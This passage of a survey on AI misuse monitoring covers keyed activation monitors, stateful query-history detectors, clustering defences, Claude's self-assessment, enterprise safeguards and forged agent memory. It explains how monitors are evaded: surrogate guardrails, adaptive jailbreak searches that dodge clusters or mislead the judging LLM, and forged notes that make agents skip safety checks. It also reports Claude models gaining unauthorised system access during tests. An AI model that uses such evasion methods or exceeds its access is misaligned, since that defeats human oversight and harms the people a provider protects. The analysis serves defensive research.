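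Aremu and colleagues did not study attackers who can query the monitor, and they make no claims about them. This is a serious omission, because a provider that blocks flagged answers reveals the monitor's verdicts to attackers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that surrogate models trained on the behaviour of deployed guardrails predicted the guardrails' verdicts with an AUROC of up to 0.96.

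The labels are another weakness. A GPT model labeled which answers were harmful in the tests, and Qwen3Guard-Stream provided some of the training labels. The evasion rates would not include harmful answers that both models missed.

The history of a similar defence also gives reason for caution. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted weaknesses in image classifiers for attackers' searches to find. An attack that used one produced a pattern of activations that a hidden detector could recognise by its cosine similarity to a stored signature. With every category protected, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

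Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, offered to test the defence. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that his attack reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0%. He also published a two-and-a-half-hour recording of the work. Shan and colleagues then made the signature harder to predict by having the detector ignore a random selection of neurons. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes attacks that evaded that version too, and the defence's developers confirmed this.

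Those attackers had the classifier's weights, which the keyed monitor's attackers don't have, so the same thing won't necessarily happen again. But Aremu and colleagues designed both the monitor and the attacks on it, and an outside team with more time might well find stronger attacks.

### Costs for ordinary users

Unlike a normal probe, which leaves the model unchanged, the watermark slightly alters everyone's answers. The team compared the original Qwen2.5-7B with watermarked versions on seven benchmarks, averaging over ten random seeds. The largest loss was 2.2 percentage points on HumanEval, or about four of its 164 programming problems. Scores also fell by 1.7 points on school mathematics, 1.4 on following instructions and 1.3 on harder mathematics. Scores on the other three changed by 0.6 points or less.

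These losses are small, but a provider would impose them on every user to catch a few. The instruction-following score didn't change on a 14-billion-parameter version, which is encouraging for larger models. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may not capture the loss in a service with millions of users.

### One direction for each secret

With several random directions, a monitor can also show which rule an answer broke. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere with each other very little. The team tested this with 20 invented people, each with a short biography and a password-like secret. They trained a model to remember these facts and to turn its activations towards a person's direction when it revealed something about that person.

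The monitor attributes an answer to the person whose direction has the highest average cosine similarity. For answers that revealed something, this was correct 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

The team also tested each direction as a detector for its own person. Average recall was 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate in the jailbreak tests. Across the 11,900 prompts that should not have triggered the detector, that rate corresponds to about one false alarm.

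The 20 people stand in for 20 policies that a provider might want to enforce separately, such as rules on weapons, malware and private data. But real policies are much less distinct than invented biographies. A request for malware that steals private data would break two policies, and many answers would be borderline. The results show that a model can carry 20 separate signals, and that these signals work well for facts the model learned during the same training.

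### Monitoring that users can't see

Aremu and colleagues warn that their method could be used for covert surveillance. A provider could enforce rules that users might dispute if they knew about them, and users cannot notice the monitor. Because each subject can have its own direction, a provider could also track answers about a political movement as easily as answers about explosives. The team says that such a monitor needs transparency, due process and oversight, and that its effects depend on where a provider sets the threshold, what it records and how it responds to a flag.

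If the method meets Kerckhoffs's standard, a provider can tell users that it monitors their conversations, which subjects it looks for, and how often it wrongly flags harmless answers, without revealing the direction it uses as the key.

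## Spotting an attack from the history of queries

The keyed monitor scores each answer separately, so it treats an attacker's thousandth attempt just like the first. But automated attacks usually need many attempts, each a slight change from an earlier one, and the series can reveal the attack even when no single request does. A stateful detector compares each new query with a history of earlier ones. The attacker wrote many of those earlier queries but doesn't know how the detector decides that two queries are alike.

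### Detecting the search for an attack

Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. Without access to the classifier's weights, the attacker needs thousands of queries to find such a change, altering the image a little and checking the label each time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search instead of the finished image.

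Their detector needs a measure of similarity. Comparing pixels works badly, because shifting or rotating a photo slightly can change most of its pixel values. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a similarity encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. The training loss is

loss = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different images, and m² is 10. If the image and its copy are 1 apart, the first term is 1. If the different images are 2 apart, the second term is 10 − 4 = 6, and if they are 4 apart, it is 0. Training therefore pulls the encodings of an image and its copy together and pushes those of different images at least √10 (about 3.2) apart.

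The service stores the encodings of each user's recent queries. For every new query, it finds the k nearest stored encodings and averages their distances. It flags the query if the average is below a threshold. The table shows made-up cases with k = 3 and a threshold of 2.5.

| New query | Distances to the three nearest | Average | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step of an attack | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | yes |
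| Holiday photo, uploaded a second time | 0, 6, 9 | 5 | no |
| Unrelated photo | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | no |

Averaging over several neighbours stops one accidental duplicate from raising an alarm. The team used k = 50. A larger k allows a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, but the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries, and the benefit levelled off at about 50. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if a user submitted them all in random order. When the detector flags a query, the service clears the stored queries and cancels the account.

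### The price of an attack in accounts

The detector forces an attacker to keep opening accounts, but it doesn't make an attack impossible. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how many times each attack was detected before it succeeded. They tested two standard attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Both always succeeded eventually, but the first was detected 288 times on average and the second 6,377 times. The detector caught the first attack almost as often as it could. That attack took 14,720 queries, and the detector has to store another 50 queries after each detection before it can flag one, so it could flag at most one query in 51, or about 289 in all.

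The team then altered each image before sending it, so that successive queries looked less alike. The most effective version used a neural network trained to make these alterations. It succeeded 76% of the time and was detected an average of 97 times. A detector that compared pixels instead of encodings caught the same attack only 12 times, so with the encoder the attacker needed about eight times as many accounts.

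Chen and colleagues kept the encoder secret. An attacker could try to learn how it works from which accounts get cancelled, but the researchers calculated that each cancelled account would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information, so they expected learning the encoder to take thousands of accounts. They also suggested delaying each cancellation so the attacker can't tell which query caused it.

The defence has two gaps. An attacker who develops the altered image entirely on a surrogate sends no series of queries to detect. And needing 97 accounts is a serious obstacle only if each one requires something like a new phone number or credit card.

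### Blacklight's fingerprints

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have as many accounts as they want. It therefore keeps one history for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of cancelling accounts. Comparing each query with every user's earlier queries would be slow with the 2019 method, because its search time grows with the number of stored queries.

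Blacklight makes the search fast by reducing each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 3,053 runs.
3. It adds a secret random value, called a salt, to each run and applies a hash function, which turns the run into a number that looks random and can't be reversed.
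4. It sorts the 3,053 hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of a single earlier query. Each pixel value appears in at most 20 of the hashed runs, so changing one value alters at most 20 of the image's 3,053 hashes. On average, this changes about 0.33 hashes in the fingerprint. Two unrelated images share almost no hashes.

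To find a match, Blacklight looks up each of the 50 hashes in a table that lists which earlier queries contained it, then finds the query that comes up most often. The search time hardly depends on how many queries the table holds. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes.

Only the salt has to stay secret. An attacker may know the length of the runs, the rounding and the threshold, but without the salt they can't work out which 50 runs will end up in the fingerprint. This comes close to Kerckhoffs's principle. The salt is also much easier to change than the keyed monitor's direction, and Blacklight picks a new salt whenever it empties its history, for example once a day.

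Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished, usually within two to seven queries, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. They also compared it with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, against attackers who carry on after being caught:

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, 2019 detector | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
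|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with confidence scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The 2019 detector's figures are low because it can flag at most one in every 51 queries, or just under 2%. It relies on account cancellation to stop the attacker, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when accounts are free.

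Blacklight also detected every successful attack that altered its queries with noise, shifts or rotations. An attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the daily reset would have needed about three years to complete even the fastest attack. But the false-positive rate comes from standard test sets, in which few images repeat. On a public service, thousands of people may upload the same popular picture, and Blacklight would presumably reject all but the first.

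In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised the success rate of attacks on stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100%. This was possible because the defences' responses reveal which queries they treat as similar.

### Catching related queries and sparing innocent ones

A detector that accepts a looser match catches more of an attack's queries, but it also flags more harmless queries that look alike. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well any such detector can do.

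Their simplest model is easiest to follow when each query is a single number. Every harmless query lies near its own whole number. The detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query gave the same result. The attacker takes an earlier query and adds random noise with standard deviation β. If F is the false-positive rate, the share of the attacker's queries that the detector flags is at most

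1 − (1 − F) × P(the noise is larger than 0.5 in either direction).

| Spread of the attack's queries (β) | Chance that the noise exceeds 0.5 | Most the detector can catch, F = 1% | Most the detector can catch, F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 38.9% | 44.5% |

Spreading out the queries weakens the detector much more than tightening the limit on false alarms does. For queries made of many numbers, Hooda and colleagues' formula is correct but very loose. It counts a query as missed only if the noise moves every number by more than 0.5, but moving one number that far is enough to prevent a match.

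A second result covers encoders that preserve distances approximately. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor between K_L and K_U, and harmless queries are M apart on average, the detector can catch at most

P(length of the noise ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − F)).

So detection is harder when harmless queries are close together. But the formula is a poor guide to how much a lower false-positive rate hurts detection. Reducing F from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit on the noise by less than 1%.

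The experiments are stronger evidence of the trade-off. In tests on up to a million images with two detectors, one of them Blacklight, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attack's queries moved farther apart. But the attacker also learned less from widely spaced queries about which way to change the image.

### From images to language

This is harder with text, partly because a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the same aim, while a small change to an image leaves most of its pixels roughly as they were. For example, "How do I know if I have the flu?" and "What are the symptoms of influenza?" have almost no words in common. Fingerprints like Blacklight's were used to find plagiarism and spam in text long before they were used on images. They work well on copied passages but would miss most paraphrases.

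Harmless chatbot requests are also much more alike than harmless image uploads, so M, in Hooda and colleagues' terms, is small. Thousands of people ask a chatbot to improve a cover letter, but two strangers rarely upload nearly identical photos.

A detector can handle paraphrases with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. But the better it ignores wording, the more it groups an attacker with innocent people interested in the same subject. Similarity alone is then no longer evidence of an attack, so the system also needs a way to judge what the similar requests have in common.

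Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for attacks in the history of queries, mainly to catch harmful tasks that attackers split across accounts. It clusters all users' requests by meaning, and a second LLM reads a cluster only when enough suspicion has built up. About 99% of the traffic is hardly delayed.

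Six red-teamers attacked successive versions for two months under 1,159 user IDs, with access to the monitor's scores and clusters. To the team's surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second LLM with fake approvals, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions.

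### A test against automated jailbreak searches

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first study of such a defence against programs that search for jailbreaks. The attacker can use many accounts and sees only whether each request was blocked.

Their defence follows Brown and colleagues' design. One LLM judges each request separately. An embedding model also turns each request into a vector. The request joins the cluster with the most similar average vector if the cosine similarity is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new cluster. Once a cluster has five requests, a second LLM reads a sample of them and decides whether together they look like an attack. If so, the defence blocks every later request that joins that cluster.

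Suppose four variants of a harmful request have got past the first LLM and formed a cluster. A fifth variant has a similarity of 0.72 to this cluster and 0.31 to the next nearest, so it joins this cluster and triggers a review by the second LLM. If the second LLM recognises the attack, the system blocks all later variants that join the cluster, and the search program no longer gets feedback on which changes help.

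The team tried to get 35 harmful requests past the defence with two search programs. In PAIR, an LLM keeps rewriting the prompt, using up to 9,600 queries per request. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) is an evolutionary search that uses up to 250,000. The table shows the share of the 35 requests that got through. The last two columns are for attacks the team adapted to the defence.

| Search program | First LLM alone | With clusters | Adapted to avoid clustering | Adapted to mislead the second LLM |
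|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Checking the query history stopped nearly all the standard attacks but almost none of the adapted ones. The figures only measure whether a request got past the filter. The team did not check whether a model would then have given a harmful answer.

One kind of adaptation worked because requests on different subjects have different vectors, even when they contain the same harmful question, so an attacker can spread them over clusters too small to trigger a review. The other worked because the second LLM can be misled like any other text classifier, and the team misled it with an attack they had prepared on a surrogate. This attack was much more thorough than the faked approvals in Brown and colleagues' exercise.

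Keeping the embedding model secret made little difference. When the attacker predicted the clusters with the same model as the defender, 97% of the requests got through with BPJ. With three other models, 89% to 91% still did. Embedding models are all trained to recognise similar meanings, so they rate largely the same texts as similar, and an attacker can use any of them in place of the defender's. An attacker has no such public substitute for Blacklight's salt, but paraphrasing removes the exact matches that hashing depends on.

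The team built a second, more elaborate defence modelled on Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use Claude. The defence also compares summaries of the requests and groups related clusters into larger ones. It stopped standard BPJ completely, but 94% of the requests got through when the attack was adapted to avoid clustering.

### Innocent users in a blocked cluster

The clusters also increased false alarms tenfold. On real conversations from public collections, the defence blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the first LLM alone. In a million requests with 100 attacks, the defence would wrongly block about 35,000 instead of 3,500. One wrong decision about a cluster affects everyone who later asks about the same subject. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second LLM might lower the rate, but they haven't tested this.

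An attacker can also cause such errors on purpose. The team raised the false-positive rate by another 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, by getting clusters of ordinary requests blocked. A provider might then have to switch the defence off. The 2019 detector didn't have this weakness, because it compared each query only with others from the same user. Sharing one history among all accounts stops attackers from starting afresh with a new account, but it also lets them affect how the detector treats other users' requests.

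Both defences in the study used general-purpose LLMs with written instructions. Classifiers trained for the job might do better, and the attacks could be stronger too. Sabolić and colleagues also note that defences that link requests by something other than vector similarity may not fail the same way.

### Making retries less useful

A history of queries might also reveal someone copying a guardrail to practise attacks on. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* proposes three countermeasures: looking for suspicious patterns in the sequence of requests and responses, withholding or obscuring answers to suspicious requests, and changing the guardrail's rules over time so that copies go out of date. None has been tested against the copying attack. The first may be harder than spotting a jailbreak search, because a good copy requires examples on many subjects, not just variants of one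 request. The second is close to silent flagging, and would also have denied the search programs the verdicts they learned from. The third resembles Blacklight's daily change of salt, except that the new rules must still be sensible, while a salt can be any random value.

Providers can also make it harder to use many accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who split a harmful task across accounts and pool the answers. If the provider can't tell who is pooling answers, and the attackers can see what was refused and try again, even an ideal defender can't keep successful attacks and wrongful refusals both rare. The paper concludes that a provider needs independent evidence linking the accounts, or must make new identities and repeated attempts expensive.

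## Claude's review of its own conversations, and monitoring across requests

In 2026, Anthropic introduced two systems that look for misuse in what users and Claude have already written. In self-assessment, Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards searches many conversations together for a harmful task that no single request reveals. An attacker can know roughly how both systems work, but normally can't see which conversations they flag.

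### A hidden question after every response

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the first system, which Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. The same model then writes a short assessment with five parts: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and one sentence on what led to the assessment.

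Suppose a user asks for a text message that imitates a bank's security warning, and Claude declines. The assessment might list the request as potentially harmful, with fraud as the category and medium priority, and include the refusal and the sentence "User asked for a message posing as a bank." Recording refusals is useful because someone whose first attempt fails may try again in another conversation.

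凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, adds that users see neither the instruction nor the assessment. Neither is added to the text that Claude reads when the conversation continues. Otherwise a user could ask Claude to repeat its last assessment.

### The KV cache

Self-assessment is cheap because Claude has just processed the conversation, and the server still holds the intermediate results. For each token, every attention head computes two vectors, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, the head computes a third vector, the query q, compares it with the keys of the text so far, and takes a weighted average of the values:

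output = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to and including that token, so they don't change when later tokens are added. The server therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, and computes keys and values only for new tokens.

With a 10,000-token conversation, a 20-token instruction and a 10-token assessment, Claude has to process only 30 new tokens if it uses the cache, though it still compares each of them with the 10,000 stored keys. A separate classifier can't use Claude's cache, because its own weights produce different keys and values. It has to read the whole conversation, and usually a written policy as well. If the policy is 2,000 tokens long, the classifier reads 12,000 tokens, 400 times as many as Claude processes.

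According to 凤凰网, the review in practice adds about ten output tokens and less than 2% extra computation. The token count presumably leaves out the explanatory sentence, which would take more than ten tokens. The extra computation is far below the 23.7% that Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added, but probably more than its later probe-based system adds. It lets Claude use its full ability to interpret the conversation, which a linear probe can't do.

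### Teaching Claude to assess

Anthropic trained Claude to review its own conversations in two stages, according to 凤凰网. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Training counted Claude's errors only in the assessment, not in the conversation before it, so that Claude would not learn to produce the harmful material it was judging. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, correctly identifying violations and their category and subcategory, recording refusals correctly, and assigning a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

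The researchers also left all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data and tested Claude on the missing type of harm. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and somewhat over 90%. The probes in Fomin's study did much worse on unfamiliar data, but Fomin left out entire datasets, each with its own style and format, while this test left out only one type of harm.

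Larger models were much better at the task. In a comparison of four model sizes at a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This is a practical advantage over a separate classifier, which Anthropic would have to replace to benefit from a better model.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high-priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier was an LLM with written instructions, so these figures measure how often two models agree and don't directly show how much real misuse Claude finds.

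The difference can be large. Suppose that 120 conversations are really harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them plus 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. In the worst case, its 78 flags include all 20 harmless conversations and it misses the 40 harmful ones that the classifier missed, so it finds 58 of 120, or 48%. In the best case, all 78 are harmful and it also finds the 40 that the classifier missed, so it finds 118 of 120, or 98%. The test would still count those 40 as false positives.

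Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its disagreements with other detectors are evidently not mistakes. However, Anthropic rewarded Claude for matching a stronger model's judgements, so a test against a similar model may not reveal errors that both of them make.

Because most conversations are harmless, a 1% false-positive rate still produces too many flags for people to read. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic narrows them down with a system that groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

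Grouping flags by account helps a great deal if false flags are independent. If staff review any account with at least five flags in a day, an innocent account with 100 conversations has about a 0.3% chance of being reviewed. If ten of the 100 conversations are harmful and self-assessment flags each with a probability of 78%, the chance is at least 99%. But false flags tend to come from the same people, because some users, such as security companies and crime novelists, may discuss alarming subjects every day. A customer with 100,000 daily conversations would also get about 1,000 false flags a day from volume alone. The priority scores therefore matter as much as the number of flags.

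### Misuse that other detectors missed

The system found one customer of Anthropic's API with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, 凤凰网 reports. In September 2026, flags from self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. The system also found people trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models on it.

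These cases are stronger evidence of the system's value than the agreement figures because they involve real misuse, but they don't show how much the system misses. Abuse involving 100,000 violations should also be easy to detect once a classifier recognises the type of content at all, since even 1% recall would produce about 1,000 flags.

### A persuaded model as its own judge

If an attacker has misled Claude into judging a harmful request legitimate, Claude may repeat that judgement when it assesses the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. He argues that small moderation models understand less, but the prompt that misled the main model has not already misled them.

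It is reasonable to worry that a story that deceives Claude when it answers a request will also deceive it when it reviews the conversation, but the two tasks are different. A model that writes a scam message because the user says it is for a film can still record that it wrote a scam message. The review also follows a new instruction and is trained separately. But the attacker's story remains in the conversation, and Claude reads it again through the cache.

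A monitor outside the conversation can be misled in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. So an independent judge may need to see less of the model's reasoning, as well as have different weights. Self-assessment can't easily leave that reasoning out, because it takes little compute only when it reuses the whole conversation.

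Anthropic's response is partly to keep other detectors in place. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of defence and have used its findings to improve their other classifiers. They also stress that self-assessment improves as Claude does, which should help with requests that a weaker model would misunderstand. It is less clear that this improvement helps when the model understands the request but has accepted a false reason for it.

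凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic used Claude's self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attacks' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. It attributes this to the feedback that blocking gives attackers, which is why Anthropic runs the system silently. Running it silently doesn't solve the problem that an attacker can persuade Claude, and the success rates don't show how often Claude missed an attack for that reason.

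### A task that no single request reveals

In self-assessment, Claude judges one conversation at a time, although Anthropic groups the results afterwards. Suppose someone planning a surprise party for a friend who turns 40 in 2026 asks, in four separate conversations, for a cake recipe for 20 people, a list of hit songs from 1986, an excuse to get a friend out of the house on Saturday afternoon, and a place to park ten cars near a narrow street. Each request is ordinary, so even a perfect judge who saw only one of them would have nothing to report, while someone who read all four could guess the plan.

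Criminals can divide their work in the same way. People who apply for remote jobs under false identities have used LLMs to write cover letters and prepare interview answers, which honest applicants also commonly ask for. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to motivate a test of how much splitting a task helps an attacker and whether a provider can detect it.

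Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. To measure how much this helps the attacker, the team needed questions that the weak model can't answer, that safe models refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. They used GPT-4.1 to produce 4,800 candidates from existing multiple-choice questions. After filtering, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

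Splitting questions helped the attacker most against the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when the team asked directly, and at most 18.7% under four standard jailbreaks. With split questions, the attacker got 50.6% right. Jailbreaks worked better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% of the direct questions correctly. These models are all old now, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a real attack, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

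### What a history adds

Brown and colleagues then tested detectors on the pieces. They made the harmless examples by taking questions that models normally answer and dividing them up in the same way. Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than chance on single requests. The next table shows the AUROC of Llama Guard 3 and a larger LLM, Llama-3-70B, with and without a user's history.

| Detector | Without history | With history |
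|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The same training raised Llama Guard's AUROC on ordinary jailbreaks to 0.89, so the split requests were harder to recognise. Activations may not help much to detect them. When the team plotted Llama-3-8B's activations in two dimensions, the jailbreaks lay near the refused questions, while most pieces of the split requests lay near harmless questions. The plot leaves out most of the information a probe could use, but the result is what one would expect if the pieces are harmless on their own.

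The simplest history is a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 in this study. It fails when ordinary requests push the relevant ones out. A better version scores each request as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history. An LLM reads these 30 together and decides whether the user is attempting something harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

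A rough calculation shows that selecting requests by score helps but isn't enough. Suppose a user has made 400 requests, 20 of which belong to a split task, and the scorer has an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, about six of the 30 stored requests will belong to the task. That is 20% of what the LLM reads, compared with 5% of the full history, but the other 24 requests are still distractions. In the experiments, mixing in many harmless requests substantially raised false alarms for every detector.

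Llama-3-70B gained much more from the history than Llama Guard did, which suggests that the ability to connect separate requests matters more than specialised training. Newer LLMs should presumably do even better. The method assumes that the provider can link all of a user's requests to that user. The clustering monitors in the previous section tried to avoid this assumption by comparing related queries across accounts.

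### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Companies often share one subscription among many employees and agents, so a provider has to look across accounts within the company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, 2026, argues that this requires keeping conversations for some time, because a monitor can't connect today's request with one deleted last week. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions a recent attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

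Many businesses, however, have contracts that require zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, tries to satisfy both requirements by changing who holds the data:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
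2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs that somebody has stolen an employee's credentials.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the report, looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do.

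The system can also reveal an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. Pogorelec writes that no staff at Anthropic or the cloud companies can read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them for training. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own cloud. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

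Sending flags to the customer is a major attraction for the banks that helped design the system, because strict rules often govern who may read their files. This arrangement works well if the attacker is a single dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password. But if the company itself is misusing Claude, the flags go to the wrongdoer. Customers also control who has access to the Safety Cases, and an insider with access could see what the monitor had flagged, so its verdicts would no longer be hidden from the attacker.

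OpenAI is testing a somewhat different arrangement called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI itself receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. This lets OpenAI act when the customer is the one misusing the model, though it has very little information to judge by.

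Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the system. It also leaves out the length of the rolling window, the rules for creating a Safety Case, and what Anthropic does if a customer ignores one. Since each customer's data sit in separate storage under separate keys, the monitor presumably can't link the parts of a task that an attacker has split across several customers, but the announcement doesn't address this.

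### The privacy cost of keeping histories

Anthropic developed the new system after customers objected to an earlier policy. From June 9, 2026, it required organisations with zero-retention agreements to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations. Law firms, banks and drug companies found the rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic temporarily restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers until the new safeguards were ready. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applied to subscribers without enterprise contracts.

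Storing the data with the customer reduces some risks. A break-in at Anthropic would not expose a bank's history, and no Anthropic employee can browse it. But an automated system still reads everything, and the customer has to protect a large archive of sensitive conversations that might not otherwise exist. With a Safety Case, an employer may also examine employees' conversations that nobody would have read before.

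Flags can be sensitive even without the conversation's text. Self-assessment labels a conversation with a type of harm and a priority, and the user can't see or correct these labels. How much this matters depends on how long the provider keeps the flags and who has access to them.

A provider could store less, since the 2025 benchmark's detector needs only 30 requests per user and a system could keep only scores and delete the text. But it would then have to recognise important requests as they arrive, and nobody could search the deleted ones for a threat discovered later. Anthropic needed old records to investigate its own security tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident in one of those it had missed. It then scanned 481 million stored transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked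 relevant, but found no further incidents of similar severity. Those were internal records, and a similar search of customers' conversations would be possible only if somebody had kept them.

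## Checking an agent's memory against a log of what it did

The model underlying an AI agent retains nothing between calls, so the agent keeps notes in an external memory and reads them before each step. An attacker who can write to that memory can mislead the agent without giving it any instructions. For example, a false note that a safety check is complete may make the agent skip the check.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes a defence called PoEM. It keeps a second record, a log that only the agent's trusted code can write to, and lets the agent skip a safety check only if the log shows that the check has already run.

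### Forged memories

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduced the attack and named it FARMA. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, but can't change the agent's code or instructions or watch it run. The attacker first adds a few entries that look like the agent's own notes. One entry, about a hospital's data pipeline, is a note that validation is complete because an earlier system did all the checks. The attacker then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

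Such entries are hard to filter. They contain no commands, and so many of them agree that a filter looking for outliers may treat them as normal. Signatures don't help either, because the plugin has permission to write and its entries are validly signed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident memory can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful.

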